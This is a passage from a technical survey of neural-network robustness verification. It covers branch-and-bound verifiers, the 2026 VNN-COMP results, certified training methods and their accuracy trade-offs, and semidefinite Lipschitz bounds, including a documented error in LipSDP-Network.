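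### A tighter bound or more cases

The running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time spent on each. A tighter relaxation reduces the number of cases but usually increases the time per case. Zhou and colleagues measured the time per case on a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 were unstable. Passing bounds through the whole network again could take 10 seconds per case, while updating the stored bounds on a clipped box took 0.3 seconds. If this step takes up most of the running time, full recomputation is faster overall only when it requires less than a thirtieth as many cases as clipping does.

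They also compared their multiplier search with Gurobi, a commercial solver, stopped after ten iterations. Gurobi needed 2.47 seconds per round, while the search took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. Both had average errors below 0.001, so the faster method's bounds were almost as tight.

However, splitting into more cases does not always make up for a loose relaxation. Chiu and colleagues tested a tighter relaxation against attacks of limited Euclidean length on five networks, and it improved verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percent over the best existing methods. With branch and bound, the improvement was 27 to 63.5 percent, so splitting did not eliminate the tighter relaxation's advantage. They add that splitting becomes less effective as the perturbation set grows, because there are more unstable neurons and the relaxation gets looser.

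### Results from the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the main track. The competition runs all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a set of questions chooses its time limits, which normally add up to at most six hours.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the questions were about text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it settled all of those. On the rest its share was 91 percent. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, came second with 3,108.

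The entry SuperSimple shows how much splitting contributes. It is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It proved 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. On malware classifiers it proved 120 and the winner 121, but on a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions it proved 54 and the winner 139. Part of the overall difference comes from how the problems were chosen, because the proposers of several sets had removed images that CROWN alone could certify.

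The results of α,β-CROWN on five of the sets were as follows.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
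| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, was the largest network in the competition, and only four tools proved anything about it. The 18 questions about it covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN answered 15 of the questions in under half a minute each and took about 18 minutes on each of the other three.

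The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, but more than a third of the questions about them remained open. Difficulty depends more on how many nonlinear steps the perturbation set leaves undecided and how loose their relaxations are. If an attacker can change only a few pixels, most of a large network's neurons may be stable. Transformers also contain smooth functions such as softmax, which no finite number of splits turns into straight lines.

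### Why verifiers still return "unknown"

If every split leaves two cases that need further splitting, each new level of the search doubles the work, so doubling the time limit allows only one more level. With single-neuron bounds, some networks force this growth, such as the one that computes the maximum of d inputs. The complexity results for verification make it very unlikely that a cleverer splitting rule could avoid it on every network.

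The competition included 100 small networks that encode random logic problems, the kind of construction behind those complexity results. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, but the logic problems had at most 100 variables. For another set, a program had rewritten networks to compute the same functions with more unstable neurons. The winner also solved all 120 of these questions, while one of the weaker tools solved 27.5 percent.

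Networks trained for certification caused more trouble. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 5 percent. The timeouts were concentrated in one network, as this comparison of two CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 2/255 shows.

| | Standard network | Wider network |
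|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Certified accuracy | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Timeouts | 6.58% | 14.33% |

The wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's. But its true robust accuracy on these images could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 percent, and the standard network's could be anywhere from 66.04 to 72.62 percent. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from this test which network is more robust. The wider network's certified accuracy may be lower only because that network is harder to verify.

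A verifier can also return "unknown" on a question that another tool answers quickly. On one competition question about these networks, α,β-CROWN found neither a proof nor a counterexample, while Vibecheck found a counterexample in about four seconds.

### Wrong verdicts

In the competition, a wrong answer loses as many points as 15 right answers earn. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty, but the published count combines wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955 penalties, and its developer attributes its poor showing partly to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it reported. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, most of them on the text classifiers. α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Rounding errors can also make verdicts wrong.

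The true number of false proofs is probably higher than this count. Except on a few questions with known answers, the organizers can reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox tests a network on sampled inputs, and its developer says that its "proved" verdicts are unsound. The organizers still credited it with 204 proofs and penalized it only twice.

The results on the vision transformers are hard to interpret for the same reason. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, each in under two seconds, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may use a much better method for these networks. But the proposers had removed the images for which PGD found a counterexample, so few false proofs would be detected, and ACT received ten penalties on other sets. The organizers hope eventually to require that every "proved" verdict include a proof that a separate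 program can check.

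## Certified training: networks shaped to suit the relaxation

The verifiers described so far work on finished networks. Certified training uses the relaxation during training, so that it gives good bounds on the resulting network. Salman and colleagues' results already showed that this can greatly reduce the share of images left uncertified. The method lowers accuracy only a little on handwritten digits, but by a great deal on photographs.

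### From a bound to a loss

Training adjusts a network's weights in small gradient steps that lower a loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which depends only on the margins:

loss = ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−margin_j))

Ideally, robust training would minimize the largest loss over the perturbation set, but computing that loss is as hard as verification. Adversarial training instead minimizes a lower bound on it, the loss at an altered image found by running a PGD attack on each training image. Certified training minimizes an upper bound, which it computes by replacing each margin with the relaxation's lower bound L_j. This gives an upper bound because smaller margins give a larger loss. If the bound is below ln 2 for an image, that certifies the image, because every L_j must then be positive.

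At the start of training, the bounds are usually far too wide to learn from. Developers therefore begin with ε = 0 and raise it gradually to its final value. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write that the original IBP method needed hundreds of passes through the data for this gradual increase. Later work shortened the schedule by starting from smaller random weights.

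### What the loss does to the network

IBP uses the absolute values of the weights to compute how wide the next box is, so every nonzero weight widens it. The loss therefore pushes weights toward zero unless they raise the margins enough to compensate.

Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) also penalizes cancellation. Suppose a network without ReLUs computes a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, and outputs a₁ + a₂. The output is 2x₁, so it ranges over [−2, 2] when both inputs are between −1 and 1. IBP gives [−4, 4] because it adds the ranges of the two x₂ terms, which should cancel. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, call the ratio of the true width to the IBP width the tightness, which is 0.5 here. For two linear layers, they prove that IBP is exact on every input box only if all the paths from a given input to a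 given output have the same sign.

That is a severe restriction. In a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the overall map can be set independently. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, that is 199 signs out of 10,000. With two inputs and two outputs, such a network cannot compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Zero weights can avoid the restriction, but they also remove connections the network could have used.

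The theorem is about linear networks, but experiments on ReLU networks are consistent with it. Mao, Müller and colleagues found that IBP training raised tightness almost to 1, while methods that don't use IBP barely changed it. They conclude that IBP gains certifiability by giving up accuracy, and that a network can be robust without being tight in this sense.

Certified training also leaves fewer unstable neurons. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained networks with eight methods in a common code base and counted how many neurons switched between on and off across 50 random perturbations of each image. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the IBP-trained network had about a third as many of these neurons as an adversarially trained one, partly because IBP training turns some neurons off entirely. Some newer methods turn off even more neurons on this task and still classify more accurately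 than IBP, so the dead neurons may not be the cause of IBP's lower accuracy.

### Why the loosest relaxation trains best

A tighter relaxation should be better to train with. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) state the reason as a theorem in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. On the weights that give the best certified accuracy under a loose relaxation, a strictly tighter one certifies all the same images, so its own best certified accuracy is at least as high.

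In practice, training with a tighter relaxation tends to give lower certified accuracy. Researchers trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations, then certified each trained network at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. To measure the tightness of each relaxation, they used it to certify one ordinarily trained network and computed the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. A larger area means tighter bounds.

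| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN-IBP takes the hidden neurons' ranges from IBP and uses CROWN only for the final bound. hBox treats linear layers exactly and uses intervals only at unstable ReLUs. Because hBox is provably tighter than IBP, the theorem applies directly to these two methods, but training with hBox gave a worse network than training with IBP. IBP also did best in four of the five other combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network on pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1 percent and IBP 40.4 percent.

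Since the theorem assumes perfect optimization, the problem must come from the gradient steps. Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter bounds. One is discontinuity. An example is the output 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight that training can change. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP gives exactly this bound. CROWN does too when w is zero or negative, because it sets the slope of its lower line to 0. As soon as w is positive, CROWN switches the slope to 1 and the bound drops from 1 to w. At w = 0.01, the gradient shows only that raising w slightly would improve the bound slightly, not that lowering w to zero would bring the bound back to 1.

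The other property is sensitivity. The slope of the triangle's upper line, u/(u − l), is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and passing lines backward through the layers multiplies and adds many such ratios. If we shift the first layer's weights by δ in a fixed direction, the IBP bound is piecewise linear in δ, while the bounds from CROWN and from Wong and Kolter are ratios of polynomials in δ. For three linear layers of 100 neurons with ReLUs between them, Jovanović and colleagues calculate that the degree could be as high as 60,000 in the worst case. Functions of this kind can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

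IBP is the only one of the five with neither defect. This fits the table but is weak evidence, since IBP differs from the others in many ways. A more controlled experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. It loosened IBP by widening every neuron's range before the ReLU. One version, the continuous one, always added the same amount on each side. In the others, the added amount jumped as the bounds moved but never exceeded that of the continuous version, so they were strictly tighter. With a widening of 2, the continuous version certified 73.4 percent of MNIST images. A version with few jumps certified more, 78.3 percent, as its tightness would suggest. The version with the most jumps certified 11.3 percent, which is what a network scores by answering "one" every time. So discontinuity can ruin training, but a small amount of it matters less than tightness.

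The tight relaxations were hard to repair directly. When Jovanović and colleagues removed the jumps from CROWN, its bounds became much looser, and none of their modified relaxations beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

If rough loss surfaces are the problem, smoothing them should let tighter relaxations train better networks than looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They replaced the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over normally distributed random changes to those weights. This averaging turns jumps in the loss into slopes, and they prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, provided the original loss does not grow too fast.

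Nobody can compute that average exactly, so they estimated it in two ways. PGPE uses no gradients. It evaluates the loss at 256 randomly perturbed copies of the network, in pairs with opposite perturbations, and uses the differences to estimate how to lower the loss. RGS is faster and averages ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies, but this does not always give the true gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps. They then certified every network with the same branch-and-bound verifier, which removes a weakness of the 2021 comparison, where the verifier changed along with the training method.

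These are the certified accuracies for a small convolutional network, with and without PGPE smoothing:

| | IBP, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

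IBP has the best result in every row with ordinary gradients, and CROWN does with smoothing, as the explanation predicts. But part of the reversal comes from IBP getting three to four points worse. Its loss was already continuous, so the drop is probably due to PGPE itself, which explores only 128 directions per step in a space with far more dimensions. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, which may have favored CROWN. At the larger value of ε on each dataset, plain IBP is still the best of the four.

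RGS gave more useful networks. On a deeper network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, smoothing raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.16 to 54.91 percent. IBP reached only 45.36 percent on the same network, so the paradox was absent even before smoothing. Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more with depth, because the errors of loose bounds compound from layer to layer. They did not train the field's standard seven-layer network because CROWN's bounds take too much computation at that size. The results suggest that roughness of the loss is a cause of the paradox, but the paper leaves open whether it is the only one.

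### Training on bounds that may be false

The most successful methods keep IBP but stop insisting that the training loss be a true upper bound. Mao, Balauca and Vechev describe three of them:

- SABR uses a PGD attack to find a harmful input, then applies IBP to a small box around that input, inside the full perturbation set.
- TAPS splits the network in two. It uses IBP for the first part and a PGD attack for the second, so that one part's overestimate of the worst case offsets the other's underestimate.
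- MTL-IBP adds the two losses in fixed proportions: (1 − α) times the loss under a PGD attack, plus α times the IBP loss.

All three losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so the training loss is no longer evidence of robustness. With SABR, for instance, a network could have a very low loss on the small box and still fail elsewhere in the perturbation set.

The final certificate is still valid because it does not depend on the training loss. After training, the weights are fixed, and a sound verifier computes bounds for them over the whole perturbation set. If the training loss was misleading, the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, so the network receives fewer certificates but no false ones.

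These methods therefore depend on strong verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues report that for one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, bound propagation alone certified 51.35 percent of the images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24 percent. At ε = 8/255 the corresponding figures were 34.64 and 35.44 percent, a gain of less than one percentage point.

The gain in accuracy comes from reducing the pressure that IBP puts on the network's weights. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) lowered the weight of the IBP term from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. As they did so, accuracy rose both on clean images and under attack. Certified accuracy rose at first, then collapsed when too little IBP remained to keep the network verifiable.

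### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table compares some of the best certified networks with adversarially trained ones. The attack in the table is AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks that is stronger than PGD alone. With ordinary training, the standard seven-layer network reaches a clean accuracy of 91.27 percent on CIFAR-10 and 47.96 percent on TinyImageNet.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
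|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD-trained | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2%* |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | – | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD-trained | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0%* |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD-trained | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4%* |
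| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | – | 30.67% |

*On the first 500 test images only.

The PGD-trained networks and CC-Dist come from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). CC-Dist and AD-CERT, a method from Melis and colleagues, both train the certified network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, while an IBP term keeps it verifiable. CC-Dist matches the teacher's internal features and keeps more clean accuracy, while AD-CERT matches the teacher's output probabilities and certifies more images. SortNet replaces ReLUs with an architecture that limits how far the output can move when the input changes. Kaulen and colleagues obtained the retuned SABR and MTL-IBP results by searching systematically over the training settings.

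Adversarial training by itself makes some photographs certifiable at the small ε De Palma used on TinyImageNet. He tried to certify an adversarially trained network on 500 images and succeeded on 17.4 percent. Those images are probably easier than average, since his own certified network scored 32.6 percent on them and about 27.6 percent overall. Adversarially trained networks are often said to have a certified accuracy of about zero, but in *CTBENCH* that claim is based on only ten images per network, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds.

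Small differences in the table mean little, because Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to half a percentage point between training runs. They also note that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set, and did the same themselves to keep their figures comparable. When they chose settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Each certificate on a test image is still correct, but the percentages overstate what to expect on new images.

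At ε = 8/255, progress has nearly stopped for ReLU networks. With careful tuning, plain IBP reaches 35.35 percent, half a percentage point below AD-CERT. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit here. If so, the limit is on what training can achieve at practical sizes, because extremely wide ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function with nearly exact IBP bounds. On MNIST, too, the methods seem to fail for a shared reason. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared six certified networks at ε = 0.3 and found that 452 of the 10,000 test images could be certified for none of them. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost no such images.

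### What a proof is worth when it costs accuracy

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the network trained with AD-CERT misclassifies 24 more of every 100 unaltered images than the PGD-trained network. It also gets about five fewer right under the strongest attacks tried. But its robust accuracy on the test set is known to within a percentage point, while the PGD-trained network's is known only to be at most 41.62 percent.

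On robustness alone, the certified network is the better choice only if the attacks have missed a weakness in at least one in seven of the images that the PGD-trained network appears to withstand. The limited evidence suggests that they miss fewer. In Salman and colleagues' exact search on a PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.03, PGD had missed at most 2 percent of such images. But both the network and the perturbations were small, and nobody can run the exact search on large networks. The comparison is closer for SortNet, whose certified accuracy is within about a point of what the PGD-trained network achieves under attack. The loss of 23 points on unaltered images remains, and it is hard to justify in a system that mostly sees such images.

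The usual reply is that some applications need a proof. A certificate, unlike an estimate based on today's attacks, still holds when someone invents a better attack. Balauca and colleagues give aircraft control and embedded medical devices as examples, where networks are often smaller than in these experiments and developers could accept slow training with tight bounds. I find this persuasive for tasks where certified training has only small drawbacks.

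On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 98.85 percent, compared with 99.43 percent for its adversarially trained teacher, and the verifier certifies 93.98 percent of the images. But no safety-critical application could rely on a classifier that gets nearly half of all unaltered photographs wrong, even with a robustness proof.

The proof also covers only inputs in the perturbation set. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption absent from their training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training made the networks much more robust to some corruptions but significantly less robust to others, including changes in brightness, many of which a person reading a digit would hardly notice.

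## Lipschitz certificates from semidefinite programs

The certificates described so far need a new calculation for every input. A Lipschitz constant can certify any number of inputs after a single calculation. The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Any upper bound on this constant also gives valid certificates, though for smaller perturbation sets.

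### From a constant to a radius

Suppose the correct class leads every other class by at least m at the input x. If the scores move a total distance D, the lead over another class shrinks by at most √2·D. The worst case lowers the correct score and raises the other by D/√2 each. A change of length r to the input moves the scores by at most Lr, so the classification stays the same as long as

r < m/(√2·L)

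Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) derive this condition in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. With a margin of m = 3 and a Lipschitz bound of L = 10, the certified radius m/(√2 L) is 0.21. That is small if the attacker can change every pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so shifting each by ε makes a change of length 28ε, and the certificate covers ε only up to 0.0076. If L bounds the slope of the margin instead of the whole vector of scores, the radius becomes m/L.

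The radius is inversely proportional to L, so a bound on L that is ten times too large makes the radius ten times too small.

### The product of the layers' norms

The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. A ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For example, let

g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1)

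This function rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from −1 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer's weights are (1, 1) and the second layer's are (1, −1). Each has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. This overestimates the Lipschitz constant because the first layer moves both neurons' inputs by the same amount, while the second layer's output changes most when its inputs move in opposite directions.

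In deep networks these mismatches multiply. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite reported overestimates by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰. Their own test, on a three-layer MNIST network of width 100, was far less extreme. The product bound was 26.78, and a method based on semidefinite programming lowered it to 17.88 in just under five minutes.

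More than half of that improvement came from rescaling. We can divide the weights entering a ReLU neuron by a positive number and multiply the weights leaving it by the same number. This changes the product of norms but not the function the network computes. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best scaling and lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

### How LipSDP uses the slopes

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, finds tighter bounds by using the fact that a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, and never changes by more than its input does. If the input changes by Δa and the output by Δz, the ratio Δz/Δa lies between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to the quadratic constraint

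Δz(Δa − Δz) ≥ 0

LipSDP looks for the smallest L² and a nonnegative multiplier λ for each neuron such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − Σ λ·Δz(Δa − Δz)

is never negative, whatever values the changes take. The terms in the sum are nonnegative for the real network, so ‖Δf‖ is at most L‖Δx‖. The expression is quadratic in the changes and linear in L² and the multipliers, which makes the search a semidefinite program. Unlike the SDPs for margins, it bounds how fast the output can change, not the output itself.

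For g, a change of d in x changes both neurons' inputs by d. Let their outputs change by p and q. With both multipliers equal to 2, we get

d² − (p − q)² = 2p(d − p) + 2q(d − q) + (d − p − q)²

Nothing on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most |d|. LipSDP therefore gives the exact constant, 1.

On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than the two earlier methods Fazlyab and colleagues compared it with. It took 5 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes on one with 3,000. To handle 500 layers of 100 neurons, they split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product of norms. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, despite later progress, LipSDP methods still scale much worse than the product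 of norms.

### What the slope constraint leaves out

The slope constraint also holds for tanh and the identity function, so it leaves out much of what is true of a ReLU. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that quadratic constraints can describe the ReLU's graph exactly, as they do in the SDP for margins.

LipSDP also leaves out the biases, which cancel when we subtract one input's values from another's. If both biases in g are 0, the neurons are identical, so the output is always 0 and the true constant is 0. LipSDP still gives 1, because its bound has to hold for every choice of biases. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, changing only the biases can move the true constant between 0 and a value proportional to the number of neurons.

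### The correction to LipSDP

The 2019 paper describes three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer. LipSDP-Network, which the paper presents as the most accurate, adds a constraint for each pair of neurons:

(Δz₁ − Δz₂)((Δa₁ − Δa₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)) ≥ 0

This constraint is false. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, give a counterexample with two ReLUs. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The second neuron's input rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The left-hand side is (0 − 1)((1.5 − 1) − (0 − 1)) = −1.5. (Their formula doubles this expression, which should give −3. The paper prints −2, but the sign is all that matters.)

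The mistake is in the proof's step from neurons' values to changes in those values. At a single input, two neurons are two points on the same ReLU graph, so the line between them has a slope between 0 and 1. But a Lipschitz bound compares changes between two inputs, and each neuron's change starts from its own point on the graph. The proof shifts the ReLU so that each neuron starts at zero, then applies a result that requires every neuron to have the same function, although the shifted functions generally differ.

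In g, both neurons' inputs change by the same amount, so Δa₁ − Δa₂ is 0 and the false constraint becomes −(p − q)² ≥ 0. This forces p = q, so LipSDP-Network treats the output as constant. Pauli and colleagues demonstrate the failure on the same network, with tanh in place of ReLU and 0.5 subtracted from the output. This version's output closely follows a cosine between −π/2 and π/2, with a steepest slope near 1, yet LipSDP-Network certifies any positive number as an upper bound on that slope.

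| Biases in g | True constant | Product of norms | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 (false) |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For a classifier, a Lipschitz bound near 0 would certify an almost unlimited radius. The solver would not report an error, because it would be solving the semidefinite program correctly. A valid constraint can lower the bound by excluding only behavior the network cannot produce. A false constraint can also lower it by excluding real behavior, which makes the relaxation unsound, so a smaller bound alone is not evidence of a better method.

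The numerical evidence in the 2019 paper could not settle the matter either. Fazlyab and colleagues report that the tightest variant almost matched the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a naive lower bound on the true constant. But this norm can exceed the true constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. Computing the gradient at an input is a reliable check, because no valid upper bound can be smaller than the gradient's norm. The slope of g at x = 0 is 1, so 0 cannot be a valid bound for g.

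Pauli and colleagues confirm that LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid, because they add up only constraints that hold for each neuron separately. The 2019 comparison with earlier methods on MNIST used these two variants, so the correction does not affect it. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) provides independent support by showing that, for one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of a natural semidefinite relaxation of the problem. A later paper by LipSDP's first author, *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), also uses only per-neuron constraints. But a July 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still cites the false lemma when it describes the multipliers LipSDP may use.

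Valid constraints can couple neurons. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) characterizes every quadratic constraint that holds for changes across a layer of ReLUs. On a simple network, these constraints gave a tighter bound than LipSDP. The full set takes too much computation for large layers, so the paper also derives a smaller family. Since all these constraints compare changes, the biases still cancel, and none can bring the bound for g below 1 when both biases are 0.

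### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even estimating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using networks whose output is zero everywhere if a logic or graph problem has no solution, and positive somewhere if it has one. Estimating the constant within any factor would require distinguishing zero from a positive number. So unless P = NP, every fast and sound method, including LipSDP, must overestimate some networks' constants by an arbitrarily large factor.

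The exact Lipschitz constant is easier to compute when a network has few inputs. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the ReLUs divide the input space into at most about n^d regions, and the network is linear on each. Listing the regions and taking the largest gradient norm gives the constant. For 1,000 neurons, the bound is about a million regions with two inputs and 10³⁰ with ten. Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long logic problems take to solve.

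Their constructions rely on positive and negative output weights that cancel. This left open the case of input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative, so the output is a convex function of the input. In 2026 several groups and an AI system independently proved that finding the steepest slope of such a function is hard, even though minimizing it is easy. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that the Euclidean problem is NP-complete with a single hidden layer. It also shows that, under standard assumptions, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of inputs. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to a family of distance measures and proves that listing the regions is again essentially the best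 method.

The two-neuron example from earlier sections, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is input-convex. Each neuron that is on adds its weight vector, here (1, 1) or (1, −1), to the gradient. The steepest slope is the length of the longest vector we can make by adding some of these weight vectors. Here it is 2, because (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). With many neurons, whether a vector lengthens the sum or partly cancels it depends on which others are selected. We are maximizing length, which is a convex function, but convexity only helps with minimizing.

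The work needed to compute a Lipschitz constant depends on how we measure distance. If we measure a change to the input by the sum of its absolute entries, the constant is the largest absolute entry of any gradient. Each entry is a linear function of the gradient, so Froese and colleagues can find the largest with 2d linear programs, where d is the number of inputs. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the constant is the largest sum of absolute entries of any gradient. Finding it takes 2^d linear programs, one for each pattern of signs, which is feasible for ten inputs but not for 784. Euclidean length does not reduce to a finite list of linear functions.

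Approximation is easier for these convex networks. For any fixed accuracy and number of inputs, there are algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the network's size, and the exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. But Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that the computation needed for greater accuracy grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Like the hardness results for verification, these theorems concern the worst case.

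### Global and local constants

A global Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest part of the function, even if that part is far from the input we want to certify. Suppose an input belongs to class A when g(x) is above 1.5. At x = 3, g is 2, so the margin is 0.5 and the global constant of 1 certifies a radius of 0.5. But g is flat between 1 and 5, so its local constant there is 0, which certifies the whole interval, a radius of 2. The true radius is 2.5, since g falls to 1.5 at x = 0.5.

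A local constant holds only inside its region, so the certified radius can never exceed the region's. A larger region can also make the certificate worse. If we extend the interval to run from 0 to 6, it includes part of the slope, the constant returns to 1, and the certified radius shrinks to 0.5.

LipSDP can also produce local bounds. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) extends it by restricting the inputs, which limits the range of each neuron. ReLU neurons that stay active or inactive throughout that range have a fixed slope of 1 or 0. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) adds a test that can confirm when a local bound is exact. However, local bounds have to be recalculated for each input, so they lose the main advantage of a global constant, which is that it only has to be computed once.

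For networks with smooth activations, a global calculation can still use local information. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, compare two upper bounds on how much an output can rise within a distance ε. One is Lε. The other is

‖∇f(x)‖ε + Kε²/2

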